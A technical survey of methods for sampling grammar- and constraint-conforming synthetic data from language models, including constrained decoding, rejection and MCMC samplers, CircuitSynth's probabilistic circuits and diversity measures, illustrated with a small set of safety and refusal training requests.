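The simplest generator picks among a placeholder's alternatives with equal probability. The Fuzzing Book's *Fuzzing with Grammars*, a textbook chapter on testing software with generated inputs, uses this method because it quickly produces complex valid inputs. But the method doesn't make every sentence equally likely. With the grammar above, half the output would be "What is phishing?", and each of the other 99 sentences would appear about once in 198 draws.

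A generator may also never finish if a placeholder can reappear inside its own expansion. In the tutorial *generating random sentences from a context free grammar* (2010), fewer than 30% of runs finished with an ordinary arithmetic grammar, where an expression can contain another expression in brackets. The exact chance of finishing is one in four when the generator chooses among expansions with equal probability. Each expression then contains three bracketed expressions on average, so most runs open brackets faster than they close them.

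To fix this, *random sampling from context free grammar* (2021) first counts the strings each placeholder can produce, adding over alternatives and multiplying along a sequence. Here ACTION can produce 9 strings, ITEM 11, and REQUEST 1 + 9 × 11 = 100. As with plans, the program then picks each alternative in proportion to its count, so it chooses the phishing question with probability 1/100 and every sentence is equally likely.

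If the grammar allows unlimited nesting, the program needs a length limit and a separate count for each length. For a placeholder A whose rules each replace it with two placeholders, B and C, the number of derivations of length n is

N_A(n) = Σ N_B(k) × N_C(n − k),

where the sum runs over all of A's rules and all ways of splitting the length. The program starts from the shortest strings and fills in a table. This takes a number of steps polynomial in the length, so it works for long strings too.

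Giving every question an equal chance reduces the phishing question's share of the output from half to 1%, so a developer who wants more questions of that kind has to set that branch's weight by hand.

### When one sentence has two derivations

Counting derivations is the same as counting sentences only if the grammar is unambiguous, meaning that each sentence has exactly one derivation. Suppose the developer splits ITEM into two lists: chemicals (bleach, ammonia, acid, pesticide, kerosene) and fire hazards (kerosene, petrol, propane, butane, fireworks, batteries, matches). The grammar still has 100 sentences, but kerosene is on both lists, so there are 1 + 9 × 12 = 109 derivations. Sampling the derivations evenly gives the nine kerosene sentences 18/109 of the output, or 16.5%, instead of 9%.

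Deleting one "kerosene" fixes this grammar. Such overlaps can be hard to find in a large grammar, and no algorithm can decide for every grammar whether it is ambiguous. Exactly counting the distinct strings of an ambiguous grammar is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

*#CFG and #DNNF admit FPRAS* (Meel and de Colnet, 2024) settled a long-standing question by giving the first polynomial-time method for approximate counting and almost-uniform sampling from any context-free grammar. The algorithm builds samples for large pieces of text from samples for smaller pieces. When two alternatives can produce the same string, it accepts the string only from the alternative that comes first in a fixed order. In the example, it would accept "kerosene" when generated as a chemical and reject it when generated as a fire hazard. The proven bound on its running time grows with the fifteenth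 power of the text length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by about 33,000. For now, writing an unambiguous grammar is more practical.

An unambiguous grammar also makes it easy to ban phrases. A finite automaton, a machine that reads text one symbol at a time with a fixed amount of memory, can reject any text containing a banned phrase. Fremont and colleagues show how to combine such an automaton with an unambiguous grammar to get another unambiguous grammar, so exact counting and uniform sampling still work. For example, banning "buy acid" would leave 99 equally likely sentences. Combining two unambiguous grammars is much harder, because the result may be ambiguous or may not be a context-free language.

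### Language models under a grammar

A grammar alone produces monotonous and sometimes silly sentences, such as "How do I clean up propane safely?" A language model can improve the wording while the grammar controls the structure. *Generating event descriptions under syntactic and semantic constraints* (Cao, Holt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a grammar for sentences of the form "the … hit the …", whose gaps the model fills.

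Constrained decoding enforces the grammar during generation. At each step, a parser reads the text so far and returns every token that could still lead to a valid text. The program sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, rescales the rest to add up to one, and samples the next token. This requires access to the model's token probabilities, which not every commercial service provides. Every completed text obeys the grammar, but some texts hit the length limit before they are complete, for instance because the model keeps opening brackets.

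The mask also changes how often different kinds of text appear. Suppose a model opens with A 90% of the time, and 1% of those texts are valid. It opens with B the other 10% of the time, and 90% of those texts are valid. Of 1,000 texts generated without the mask, 900 open with A, of which 9 are valid, and 100 open with B, of which 90 are valid. So B should open 90 of every 99 valid texts, or 91%. Under constrained decoding, B opens only 10%. Both openings can lead to a valid text, so the mask doesn't change the probability of either one, and it then forces every text that opens with A into a valid form.

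Let P(w) be the probability that the model writes text w when nothing constrains it. The target distribution keeps the model's relative preferences among valid texts:

Q(w) = P(w) ÷ Σ P(w′) if w is valid, and 0 otherwise,

where the sum runs over all valid texts w′. To sample from Q one token at a time, a program would choose each token t with probability proportional to

P(t | text so far) × c(text so far, t),

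where c is the probability that the model, continuing freely after t, would end up with a valid text. In the example, c is 0.01 for A and 0.9 for B. Constrained decoding in effect treats c as 1 whenever it is above zero. It is therefore exact only if c is the same for all the permitted tokens at each step, as Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) note in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*. They also prove that computing c exactly is as hard as model counting for general grammars, even if the model chooses each token without regard to the ones before it.

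Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed the effect on a real model in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked Mixtral for a binary string ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allows only 00000 and the five-digit binary strings starting with 1. Under constrained decoding, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. The model chose 0 or 1 as the first digit about equally often, and after a 0 the mask allowed only 00000.

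Nie and colleagues measured the distortion as total variation distance, which is the largest amount by which the probability of any set of outputs is too high or too low. For small JSON formats (JSON is a common text format for structured records) with 3 to 24 valid strings, the distance for Qwen3-8B ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. For nested brackets, it reached 0.996, an extreme case because the model almost never wrote valid bracket strings on its own. When there were few enough valid strings to list, the researchers could compute c exactly and remove the distortion. They also showed that speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation by having a small model draft tokens for a larger one to check, does not remove the distortion.

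Constrained decoding causes little distortion if the model usually follows the format anyway. Blocking tokens never lowers the probability of a valid text, because the remaining tokens share the blocked tokens' probability. Let Z be the probability that the unconstrained model writes a valid text, and P(w) the probability that it writes a particular valid text w. The correct probability of w is P(w)/Z, and constrained decoding gives it at least P(w), so the total shortfall over all valid texts is at most 1 − Z. If a model follows a format 98% of the time, constrained decoding can't shift the share of any kind of text by more than two percentage points, provided generation always finishes.

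### Ways to correct the distortion

Rejection sampling generates whole texts without a mask and keeps the valid ones. The kept texts follow the target distribution exactly, and the method needs only a checker, not the model's probabilities. It takes 1/Z attempts per valid text on average, which is about 10 in the example with A and B but can be far higher. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, to generate test files for the database program SQLite. Only 2 of 500 unconstrained samples satisfied the paper's grammar. At that rate, 100 valid files would take about 25,000 attempts.

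Park and colleagues proposed ASAp, a method that learns from its own samples. It starts with ordinary constrained decoding, which treats c as 1 for every permitted token. After each sample, it goes back along the text, adds up the probability the model gave to forbidden tokens, and lowers its estimates of c accordingly for later samples. In the binary example, sampling 00000 once cuts the estimate for an opening 0 from 1 to less than one in a billion, because the model was very unlikely to stop after five zeros, so later samples almost always start with 1.

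Every finished ASAp sample is valid, but the distribution is correct only in the limit of infinitely many samples, and the estimates can be badly skewed before then. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp is slow when many kinds of error are possible, because it has to discover each one. In the SQLite case, 100 ASAp samples were further from the target distribution than samples from plain constrained decoding.

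Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues instead improve one text repeatedly, using a Markov chain Monte Carlo method. This is a random walk that visits each valid text, in the long run, in proportion to its target probability:

1. The program generates a first text w by constrained decoding.
2. It cuts w at a random position and writes a new ending by constrained decoding, which gives a candidate w′.
3. It replaces w with w′ with probability α, and otherwise keeps w.
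4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 a chosen number of times and returns the last text.

The acceptance probability is

α = min{1, [P(w′) × q(w | w′)] ÷ [P(w) × q(w′ | w)]},

where q(w′ | w) is the probability of proposing w′ from w. The rule favours texts that the model likes and corrects for texts that constrained decoding proposes too often. The sum in the definition of Q appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so nobody has to compute it.

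In the example with A and B, suppose the program always rewrites the whole text, and that the mask favours all A texts equally and all B texts equally. The program then always accepts a move from A to B, and accepts a move from B to A one time in 90. B's share starts at 10%, rises to 66% after 10 steps and 88% after 30, and approaches 91%. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues prove that an extra step never takes the distribution further from the target. But the method has no stopping rule, so a user doesn't know how many steps are enough. Ten steps here also take about as much computation as rejection sampling, which would be exact. The random walk is more useful when valid texts are much rarer than one in ten.

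Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, keep the exactness of rejection sampling but waste fewer attempts. Their method, CARS, works like this:

1. The program draws a text from the model, excluding any beginnings already known to be invalid.
2. It keeps the text if it is valid and discards it otherwise.
3. In both cases, it goes through every position the text reached before becoming invalid, and records all the tokens that the grammar forbids there.
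4. It removes the probability of those invalid beginnings from future draws.

Removing invalid beginnings does not remove any valid texts, so the probabilities of all valid texts rise by the same factor and the samples follow the target distribution exactly. ASAp keeps similar records, but it forces every sample to be valid, which distorts its early output.

One invalid text can rule out many others. In an example from Parys and colleagues, the grammar allows sums of the digits 0 and 1, and the model writes "0++". An older method, adaptive rejection sampling, would exclude only texts starting with "0++", which account for about 9% of the model's probability. CARS also excludes texts starting with "+", "2", "01" and so on, which together account for more than 60%.

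CARS works poorly when texts break the rules only late in the sequence. If a rule requires a particular token in position 20, each failure excludes just one of a huge number of possible beginnings. On one SQL task, CARS could not produce 100 valid files in 2,000 attempts with Llama-3.1-8B or either of two Qwen models. Its records took up about 430 megabytes in a typical run but 285 gigabytes in the worst.

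When a developer will use the same grammar many times, estimating c in advance may take less compute. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) generates 1,000 unconstrained texts and records the parser's state at every token and whether the whole text was valid. It trains a small model on these records to predict c, then multiplies each permitted token's probability by the prediction. On 14 grammars for short logical expressions, the output was on average four to five times closer to the target than with constrained decoding, at nearly the same speed. The samples are always valid if they finish, but their distribution is only approximate. On one of four database queries, the correction made the distortion worse. The model would also have few valid examples to train on in a case like the SQLite one, where only about four of the 1,000 texts would be valid.

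### Does a more faithful sample help?

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues measured Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ. On program-synthesis tasks, ten steps of their method reduced it by a factor of 2.1 to 5.1 compared with constrained decoding, depending on how they chose where to cut the text. Always rewriting the whole text worked best.

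They also tested whether better samples were more useful. For each method they generated 100 files, gave them to a program that mutates files to search for bugs, and ran it for an hour. They then measured branch coverage, the share of the decision paths in the tested software that ran at least once:

| Source of the 100 files | SQLite | XML parser |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings from the grammar, no language model | 25.0% | 8.5% |
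| Constrained decoding | 28.3% | 10.7% |
| ASAp (the paper gives two figures) | 28.7% or 29.9% | 10.7% or 11.1% |
| Markov chain, rewriting the whole text | 32.4% | 12.0% |
| Markov chain, cutting anywhere | 32.9% | 12.2% |
| Markov chain, cutting where the model is uncertain | 33.7% | 12.8% |

All three versions of the Markov chain beat constrained decoding. Among the three, those closer to the target had lower coverage on SQLite. The differences were small, but they suggest that matching the model's distribution and covering more of the software are separate goals. The random strings did worst, so varied structure was not enough without realistic content.

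Parys and colleagues ran similar tests with an XML format. CARS needed 440 attempts to produce 100 valid files, while rejection sampling had not produced 100 after 2,000. The files from CARS reached about 7,985 lines of code, compared with 7,115 for constrained decoding and 7,965 for the Markov chain. Exact sampling therefore covered almost no more code than the Markov chain's good approximation. When the model had to translate questions into database queries, CARS got 57.8% right, the Markov chain 56.9% and constrained decoding 52.5%. The Markov chain used 10 samples per query, while CARS used 1.1.

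### What a grammar can fix in safety data

A grammar can require every training example to be a record with certain fields, such as intent, request, response type and reply. It can limit the intent to three listed values and require the response type to be "help" when the intent is "benign". It can also ban particular strings. Constrained decoding then guarantees that every finished record follows these rules.

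The request and the reply have to be nearly free text, and a grammar does little to control what free text means. Cao and colleagues give "The table ran the marathon" as an example of a grammatical sentence that describes something no one would expect. In their experiments, people rated sentences by experts as slightly more natural and typical than sentences from a constrained language model. Similarly, a record can have "help" in the right field and still contain a refusal, so a judge still has to check the finished text.

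A small closed grammar is an exception, because a person can read every sentence it produces. Someone could read all 100 requests in the grammar above and judge them harmless, and that judgement would apply to every later sample. But changing the grammar can add sentences that nobody has checked. Adding "make" to the list of actions creates 11 new sentences, including "How do I make fireworks safely?", which may call for a more careful reply than a question about storing them.

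For many record formats, the choice of sampler will make little difference. A model that follows the format 98% of the time needs only about 1.02 attempts per valid record under rejection sampling, and constrained decoding can barely distort its output. CARS and the Markov chain are worth their added complexity when a model rarely produces the format on its own.

Exact sampling can be the wrong goal. Suppose that a model, without constraints, marks 60% of requests as benign and 40% as ambiguous. It helps with benign requests 95% of the time, but gives partial help with ambiguous ones only 10% of the time and refuses the rest. If the rules require help for benign requests and partial help for ambiguous ones, exact sampling reduces the ambiguous share to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.57), or under 7%. Constrained decoding would keep it at 40%. Exact sampling therefore removes most of the examples that could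 train away the model's tendency to refuse ambiguous requests, which is what the developer wants to change. Choosing the intent and response type in a plan beforehand avoids this problem, because the grammar then only has to enforce those choices. CircuitSynth uses constrained decoding this way in its last step.

Faithful sampling also preserves any lack of variety in the model. If 95% of the valid requests a model would write begin with "How do I", about 95% of an exact sample will too, however large it is. When Parys and colleagues generated molecules, the average chemical difference between them was between 0.82 and 0.85 for all seven methods, exact or not, and the gaps between methods were smaller than the variation in the results. To get more requests that begin in other ways, a developer has to change what they ask the model to write, for example by varying the plan or the prompt.

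## CircuitSynth: valid plans with controlled proportions

A developer who chooses the plan before the text needs plans that are always valid and come in the right proportions. *CircuitSynth* draws them from a probabilistic circuit, a network of additions and multiplications that gives every possible plan a probability. The hard constraints fix the network's shape so that invalid plans have a probability of zero, and the soft constraints then adjust the numbers in it. A language model writes a text from each plan.

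### Compiling the rules

The circuit is a probabilistic sentential decision diagram, or PSDD. *Probabilistic Sentential Decision Diagrams* (Kisa, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2014) presents this type of circuit as a way to learn from data when some combinations are known to be impossible. In its example, a department offers four courses, and three enrolment rules allow only 9 of the 16 possible selections. Kisa and colleagues knew of no statistical model with a good way to rule out the other seven.

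A PSDD has three kinds of parts. A leaf gives the probabilities for one variable. A product multiplies the probabilities of parts that concern different variables. A decision node lists alternatives, exactly one of which applies to any given plan, and gives them weights that add up to one. Each alternative pairs a condition on some variables with what must then be true of others.

Real PSDDs use true-or-false variables, but the refusal set is easier to follow with whole attributes. Its circuit multiplies three parts, shown here with the weights that make all 312 valid plans equally likely:

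| Part | Condition | Weight | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent and response | benign | 1/4 | help |
| | ambiguous | 1/4 | partial help |
| | harmful | 1/2 | partial help or refusal, 1/2 each |
| Form and domain | code | 1/13 | cyberattack or fraud, 1/2 each |
| | one of the other four forms, 1/4 each | 12/13 | any of the six domains, 1/6 each |
| Setting | none | 1 | any of the three settings, 1/3 each |

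The plan (fraud, benign, code, workplace assistant, help) has a probability of 1/4 × 1/13 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/312. Changing "help" to "refusal" makes the first part, and therefore the whole product, zero, because the benign alternative leads only to help. No change to the weights can make this invalid plan possible. Kisa and colleagues prove that in every PSDD with weights above zero on all permitted alternatives, an assignment has a positive probability exactly when it satisfies the rules.

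Compiling turns the logical formula into such a network. The compiler splits the variables into two groups, works out which conditions on the first group lead to different requirements on the second, and repeats this within each group. To draw a plan, a program starts at the top and picks an alternative at each decision node according to the weights.

### Exact probabilities before generation

A program can also calculate the probability of any combination of values in one pass from the leaves to the top. It sets the leaves for every attribute outside the combination to 1, then multiplies and adds as usual. For benign code requests, the probability is 1/4 × 1/13, or about 1.9%, which matches the 6 such plans among the 312. A second pass gives the probability of each individual value. Each pass takes time proportional to the size of the circuit.

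With only a language model, the developer would have to generate many examples and count how many were of each kind. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 19 benign code requests, give or take four, and rarer combinations would need far larger samples.

Circuits can also generate only plans with a chosen feature. *ExplainFuzz* (Baiget, Maene and colleagues, 2026) used this to test software. It compiled a grammar for database queries into a circuit and fitted the circuit to example queries. The circuit could then be used to calculate how likely a query was to contain a particular command, or to generate only queries containing that command. Generating queries under such conditions raised the share of bugs they triggered from about 40% to 63%. A developer of safety data could similarly generate only benign code requests.

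### Learning the proportions from a teacher

CircuitSynth takes its initial weights from a teacher, the language model Llama-3.1-70B, which wrote 100,000 plans with matching texts. A checker discards the plans that break a rule. The program then sets each weight to the share of the remaining plans that took that alternative. If 80,000 plans remained and 12,000 of them were benign, the benign weight would be 0.15. These weights are meant to preserve what the teacher learned about which attributes go together, such as that medical trials usually involve placebos.

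A compact circuit can't keep all of that knowledge. The circuit in the table multiplies the intent part by the domain part, so it treats intent and domain as independent. If nearly all the teacher's weapons requests were harmful and most of its fraud requests benign, the fitted circuit would lose that pattern. The same thing happens in Kisa and colleagues' example, where none of the 100 students took Logic, Probability and AI without Knowledge Representation, but the fitted circuit gives that selection a probability of 0.6%. A large enough circuit can represent any distribution, but it needs more weights. For safety data, losing the pattern might even help, because it moves some benign requests into domains where the teacher wrote few.

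Valid plans can also disappear, which is a more serious problem. An alternative that the rules allow gets a fitted weight of zero if the teacher never took it. The filter makes this more likely. If a teacher usually refuses ambiguous requests, the filter discards most of its ambiguous plans, as exact sampling under a grammar would. CircuitSynth's guarantee that every valid plan can appear assumes that all weights are above zero, but the plain maximum-likelihood fitting it describes doesn't ensure this.

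Kisa and colleagues avoid zero probabilities by adding a small imaginary count for each valid combination, with the counts adding up to one extra example. This keeps every plan possible, but plans missing from the data remain very unlikely. For example, if a circuit had a separate weight for each of the 312 plans and the developer fitted it to 100,000 teacher plans, a plan missing from that data would have a probability of about 3 in 100 million. The developer would have to set a target for that plan to see it in a training set.

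### Changing the proportions as little as possible

The next step changes the weights to meet the soft constraints. Many distributions may do so, and CircuitSynth chooses the one closest to the fitted distribution. If P is the old distribution and Q the new one, it minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(z) log[Q(z)/P(z)],

where the sum runs over all plans z, subject to targets such as "at least 40% of plans are benign".

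Take the uniform distribution over the refusal set, which is 25% benign, 50% harmful and 25% ambiguous. To reach 40% benign, the least change multiplies the probability of every benign plan by 0.40/0.25 = 1.6 and that of every other plan by 0.60/0.75 = 0.8. The result is 40% benign, 40% harmful and 20% ambiguous. The divergence is

0.4 × ln 1.6 + 0.6 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.054 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Taking all 15 percentage points from the harmful plans would give 0.063, and taking them all from the ambiguous plans would give 0.096. In the circuit, only the three intent weights change.

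When the starting distribution is uniform, this adjustment gives the same result as the earlier sampler, which tossed a weighted coin to choose between a benign list and a list of everything else. The two methods differ when the starting distribution is fitted to a teacher. If 90% of the teacher's benign requests were questions, 90% still would be after the adjustment, because the probability of every benign plan is multiplied by the same factor. More generally, the smallest adjustment preserves the teacher's proportions unless a target conflicts with them. It also can't give positive probability to a plan whose fitted probability is zero, since any Q that did so would have an infinite divergence from P.

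CircuitSynth describes the adjustment as a convex problem, one where standard methods can find the best solution. Its main text cites *Probabilistic Circuits with Constraints via Convex Optimization* (Ghandi, Quost and de Campos, 2024) for the claim that the probability of a feature is a linear function of the circuit's weights. But that paper gets linearity by changing only the leaves and holding all the other weights fixed. When every weight can change, the probability of a combination is often a product of weights, and CircuitSynth's appendix calls it "multilinear". The appendix proposes rewriting the problem in terms of how much probability flows along each connection. This works for the benign share, but not for a pair of attributes that the circuit treats as independent.

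Suppose a developer wants 5% of plans to be benign code requests. With a list of all 312 plans, they could raise the probability of the six that match. But in the circuit, the share of benign code requests is always the benign share multiplied by the code share. If the benign share stayed at 25%, code requests would have to rise from 7.7% to 20% of the whole set, and most of them would be harmful or ambiguous.

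Ghandi and colleagues avoid this by keeping all the variables in a target together in the same leaves, which list every combination of them. Intent and form have only 15 combinations, but the number grows exponentially with the number of variables that targets tie together. When the number of combinations is manageable, the method is exact and takes fairly little computation. On census data it removed a gap of nearly 18 percentage points between the sexes in a circuit's predictions, while accuracy fell from 82.6% to 79.5%.

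As with the coin-toss sampler, a finite set can still miss these targets unless the developer fixes the number of plans of each kind. CircuitSynth claims only that the statistics of a batch "will converge" to them. Rare combinations are the most likely to be missing. If a combination has a probability of 0.1%, about 37% of sets of 1,000 plans won't contain it.

### Plan error and writing error

A smaller "student" model, Llama-3.1-8B, generates the text after being fine-tuned on the teacher's pairs of plans and texts. For each plan, a program builds a finite automaton that accepts only token sequences compatible with the plan's values, and constrained decoding restricts the student to those sequences.

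This design splits the possible errors into two parts:

P(invalid text) ≤ P(invalid plan) + P(invalid text, given a valid plan).

Compiling the rules makes the first term zero. CircuitSynth argues that the total also goes to zero, "assuming the FSA accurately reflects the syntax of z", where the FSA is the automaton and z is the plan. But correct syntax is not enough for safety data, because an automaton can require a reply to begin with "I can't help with that" and the student can still go on to give harmful instructions.

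In CircuitSynth's tests on factual text, 99%, 97% and 98% of the generated facts matched the plan on the three benchmarks, so some writing error remains. The error rate would probably be higher for safety data. With 40% benign plans and the expert pass rates from the earlier example (65% for benign plans and 91% for the rest), about 19% of the finished examples would fail even though every plan was valid.

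*CasualSynth* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a later system from the same team, treats writing error as the central problem. The paper notes that a language model tends to replace an unusual combination with a stereotype. Given a plan for someone with a high income who spends little, the model may write about a big spender. Discarding failed texts then removes rare plans more often than common ones. A benign weapons question with a helpful answer could easily be one of the rare plans.

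CircuitSynth discards the failed text but keeps the plan. A program extracts the attribute values from the text and compares them with the plan. The model then receives a list of the wrong values and generates the text again. Suppose unusual plans make up 10% of a set and succeed 60% of the time, while the others succeed 98% of the time. Discarding every plan that fails once would cut the unusual share to 6.4%. With up to three attempts per plan, it would be 9.4%, even if the feedback didn't help.

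With 70-billion-parameter models, the system converted more than 96% of plans into matching texts. It logs the plans that never succeed, so a developer can see what is missing. The tests used attributes that are fairly easy to extract, such as a patient's temperature. Deciding whether a reply really refuses is harder and would need a judge, whose mistakes would carry over into the loop.

### Results on facts and puzzles

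The main method compared with CircuitSynth in the tests is *TreeSynth* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which has no formal checker. *TreeSynth* uses a language model to write varied examples of a task, another to name one dimension that separates them, and a model to fill in the missing values of that dimension. Repeating this for each value produces a tree, and a model writes the same number of examples for each of its end points. The branches are meant to cover every case without overlapping, but only language models judge whether they do. On safety data, a model might split harm into fraud and cyberattack, although phishing is both, or it might leave out self-harm. A circuit can handle the overlap by giving fraud and cyberattack separate true-or-false variables, but someone still has to identify self-harm as a missing category.

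Two of the three benchmarks, WebNLG and DART, consist of structured facts that a model has to put into words. WebNLG covers subjects such as airports and astronauts, and DART draws on a wider range of Wikipedia tables. The third consists of logic puzzles based on ZebraLogic. In the table, "valid" is the share of outputs that parse and obey the schema, and "coverage error" is the typical deviation from the target frequency of rare concepts:

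| Benchmark | Method | Valid | Coverage error | Rare-combination coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.4% | 0.22 | 15.2% |
| | TreeSynth | 96.8% | 0.14 | 35.2% |
| | PSDD without a teacher | 100% | 0.29 | 10.5% |
| | CircuitSynth | 100% | 0.03 | 52.1% |
| DART | Llama-3.1-8B | 64.2% | 0.31 | 9.5% |
| | TreeSynth | 92.4% | 0.19 | 25.1% |
| | PSDD without a teacher | 100% | 0.35 | 7.4% |
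| | CircuitSynth | 100% | 0.05 | 46.8% |
| ZebraLogic | Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 0.45 | 2.1% |
| | TreeSynth | 81.2% | 0.28 | 18.5% |
| | PSDD without a teacher | 100% | 0.38 | 6.8% |
| | CircuitSynth | 100% | 0.06 | 42.5% |

The circuit without a teacher produced only valid outputs, but on WebNLG and DART it covered fewer rare combinations than Llama did without constraints. CircuitSynth covered many more but still missed about half of the rare combinations. The paper's list of metrics doesn't define this coverage measure, so it is unclear which combinations count as rare.

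An ablation, which removes components one at a time, separates the effects of the rules and the adjustment. With neither, 18.8% of outputs broke a hard constraint, compared with 12.5% for the teacher. Compiling the rules cut violations to 0%, but the divergence from the target proportions was still 0.24. Adding the adjustment reduced the divergence to 0.09. The adjustment without the rules reached 0.08 but left 14.2% of outputs in violation, so enforcing the rules barely worsened the balance in this test.

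The perfect score on puzzles is less impressive than it looks. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) generates puzzles with two to six houses and up to six attributes, such as the occupant's name and favourite drink. The clues leave exactly one correct arrangement, out of about 10¹⁷ for the largest size. Once the clues are compiled into a circuit, that arrangement is the only one with a positive probability, so the circuit has in effect solved the puzzle. The unconstrained baselines were small language models from 2024 that had to reason without a solver. CircuitSynth credits its adjustment with finding the "exact uniform distribution" over solutions, but with only one solution there are no proportions to adjust.

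None of these experiments used safety data. The clues determine whether a puzzle answer is right, but the value "partial help" has no exact definition to compile. CircuitSynth also evaluates training only by how well a model trained on the generated data predicts text, which is weak evidence of whether the model would refuse the right requests. On the puzzles, the model needed 2.35 bits per token with CircuitSynth's data and 3.12 with TreeSynth's.

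Some of the reported figures also conflict. TreeSynth's overall validity on ZebraLogic is given as 81.2%, the same as its figure for the hard puzzles alone. It scored 91.2% on the easy puzzles and 85.6% on the medium ones, so with 3,000 easy, 4,000 medium and 3,000 hard puzzles the average should be about 86%. On DART the mismatch favours TreeSynth, whose overall score of 92.4% is higher than its score on any of the four listed subsets (84.2% to 89.1%). CircuitSynth's divergence from the true attribute distribution on ZebraLogic is 0.14 overall but 0.02 to 0.04 in the separate subsets. CircuitSynth leads whichever figures are used, but the size of its lead is unreliable.

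The TreeSynth paper tested the method on mathematics, programming and psychology, where it raised data diversity by up to 45.2% over other methods. The comparison with CircuitSynth therefore also depends on how well the CircuitSynth team adapted TreeSynth to facts and puzzles.

### When the rules are dense

Exact probabilities are quick to compute only if the circuit is small. CircuitSynth's circuit for WebNLG has about 150,000 weights, and compiling and adjusting it took about four hours on a machine with eight high-end GPUs. *Neuro-Symbolic Entropy Regularization* (2022) notes that, in the worst case, a compiled circuit's size grows exponentially with the size of the constraint. Better compilers can't always prevent this. *New Limits for Knowledge Compilation and Applications to Exact Model Counting* (Beame and Liew, 2015) proves that for a large class of natural database queries, every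 circuit of the kind underlying a PSDD must be exponentially large.

The size of the circuit depends more on how the rules connect the variables than on the number of rules. These connections can be drawn as a diagram with a line between any two variables that share a rule. The diagram's treewidth measures how interconnected the variables are. It is 1 if the diagram is a tree and n − 1 if all n variables are connected to one another. With n variables and treewidth w, the size of the circuit is at most proportional to n × 2ʷ. For 200 variables, that product is 3,200 when w is 4 and over 200 billion when w is 30. In an image-recognition experiment in *Moose* (2026), increasing the size of the problem from 3 to 4 raised the treewidth and made compilation take 40 times as long.

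CircuitSynth reports that schemas written by people, including those for WebNLG and ZebraLogic, typically have a treewidth of at most 4. The largest ZebraLogic puzzles must exceed this, because their six houses all need different values for each attribute, which connects six variables to one another and makes the treewidth at least 5. These puzzles are still small enough to compile, but a safety policy with dozens of exceptions that refer to each other might not be.

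The refusal set is small enough for a program to list, so it doesn't need a circuit. A circuit is most useful when there are too many valid plans to list but each rule usually links only a few attributes. If the rules are too interconnected to compile, the developer can instead use samplers such as UniGen, which don't build the whole circuit, but then loses the exact probabilities.

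## Measuring coverage by taxonomy, combination and internal feature

Coverage is the share of items on a list that appear in a dataset, so a coverage figure, such as CircuitSynth's for rare combinations, means little without the list. For training data, the list can be a tree of topics, the valid combinations of a plan's attributes, or features that researchers find inside a language model.

Diversity is how much the examples in a set differ from each other. It can be measured without a list of items to cover, and different measures count different kinds of difference.

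### Measures of diversity

Category entropy measures how evenly the examples fall under a set of labels. If a share pₖ of them has label k, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ.

The entropy H is zero if every example has the same label, and log K if K labels are equally common. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (Katragadda, Cody and colleagues, 2023) measures sampling bias as 1 − H/log K. Under uniform sampling, only 7.7% of the plans in the refusal set are code requests, but the bias over the five forms is 0.036, so the shortage barely affects this measure.

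N-gram measures are based on wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. One common measure, Distinct-2, divides the number of different two-word runs in a set by the total number of two-word runs. Other measures count the n-grams that two texts share.

Embedding distance is meant to measure how much texts differ in meaning. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. The score is the average distance between embeddings across all pairs of texts.

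The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2023, starts from a matrix K of similarities between every two of the n examples, with 1 for identical ones. If λ₁ to λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, the score is

exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

The score works like an effective number of different examples in a set of n. It is 1 if all the examples are identical and n if no two have anything in common.

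These measures can rank the same two sets in opposite orders:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | How do I spot phishing? | How do I report fraud? |
| | Which signs reveal scam emails? | How do I report harassment? |
| | Can banks refund stolen money? | How do I report hacking? |
| | What makes invoices look fake? | How do I report drug-dealing? |
| Distinct-2 | 16/16 = 100% | 7/16 = 44% |
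| Entropy over harm domains | 0 | log 4, the maximum for four requests |

Set A never repeats a two-word sequence but covers only fraud. Set B covers four domains using one template. Most developers would want B's range of harms, but a model trained only on B might learn to help whenever a request begins with "How do I report".

Two sets can also have the same average embedding distance but different Vendi scores. Suppose a set contains two unrelated requests and an exact copy of each. Its average pairwise distance (1 minus the similarity) is 0.67 and its Vendi score is 2. A set of four different requests, where every pair has a similarity of one third, has the same average distance but a Vendi score of about 3.5. Someone who looked only at average distance couldn't tell that half of the first set is copies.

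### A tree of topics

Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation*, describe Simula, a system that builds its list before generating any data:

1. A language model proposes the main ways in which examples can vary. For safety data, these might include the type of harm and the kind of user.
2. The model expands each of these into a tree, one level at a time. It makes several proposals for the branches under each node, and then a separate call adds, removes or merges branches.
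3. The program samples nodes from the trees, and the model turns each combination into instructions for one or more examples. It makes some of the instructions more complex.
4. The model writes the examples, then checks whether each one meets its requirements. The program discards the failures or has the model revise them.

As in TreeSynth, there is no formal checker. The model plans which trees to sample together to avoid senseless combinations, but the plan is not guaranteed to exclude them all.

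To measure coverage, a model assigns each example to the most relevant node, and a program calculates the share of nodes at each level that have at least one example. Suppose a tree has six harm domains with five topics under each. Six examples, one per domain, cover 100% of the first level but only 20% of the second.

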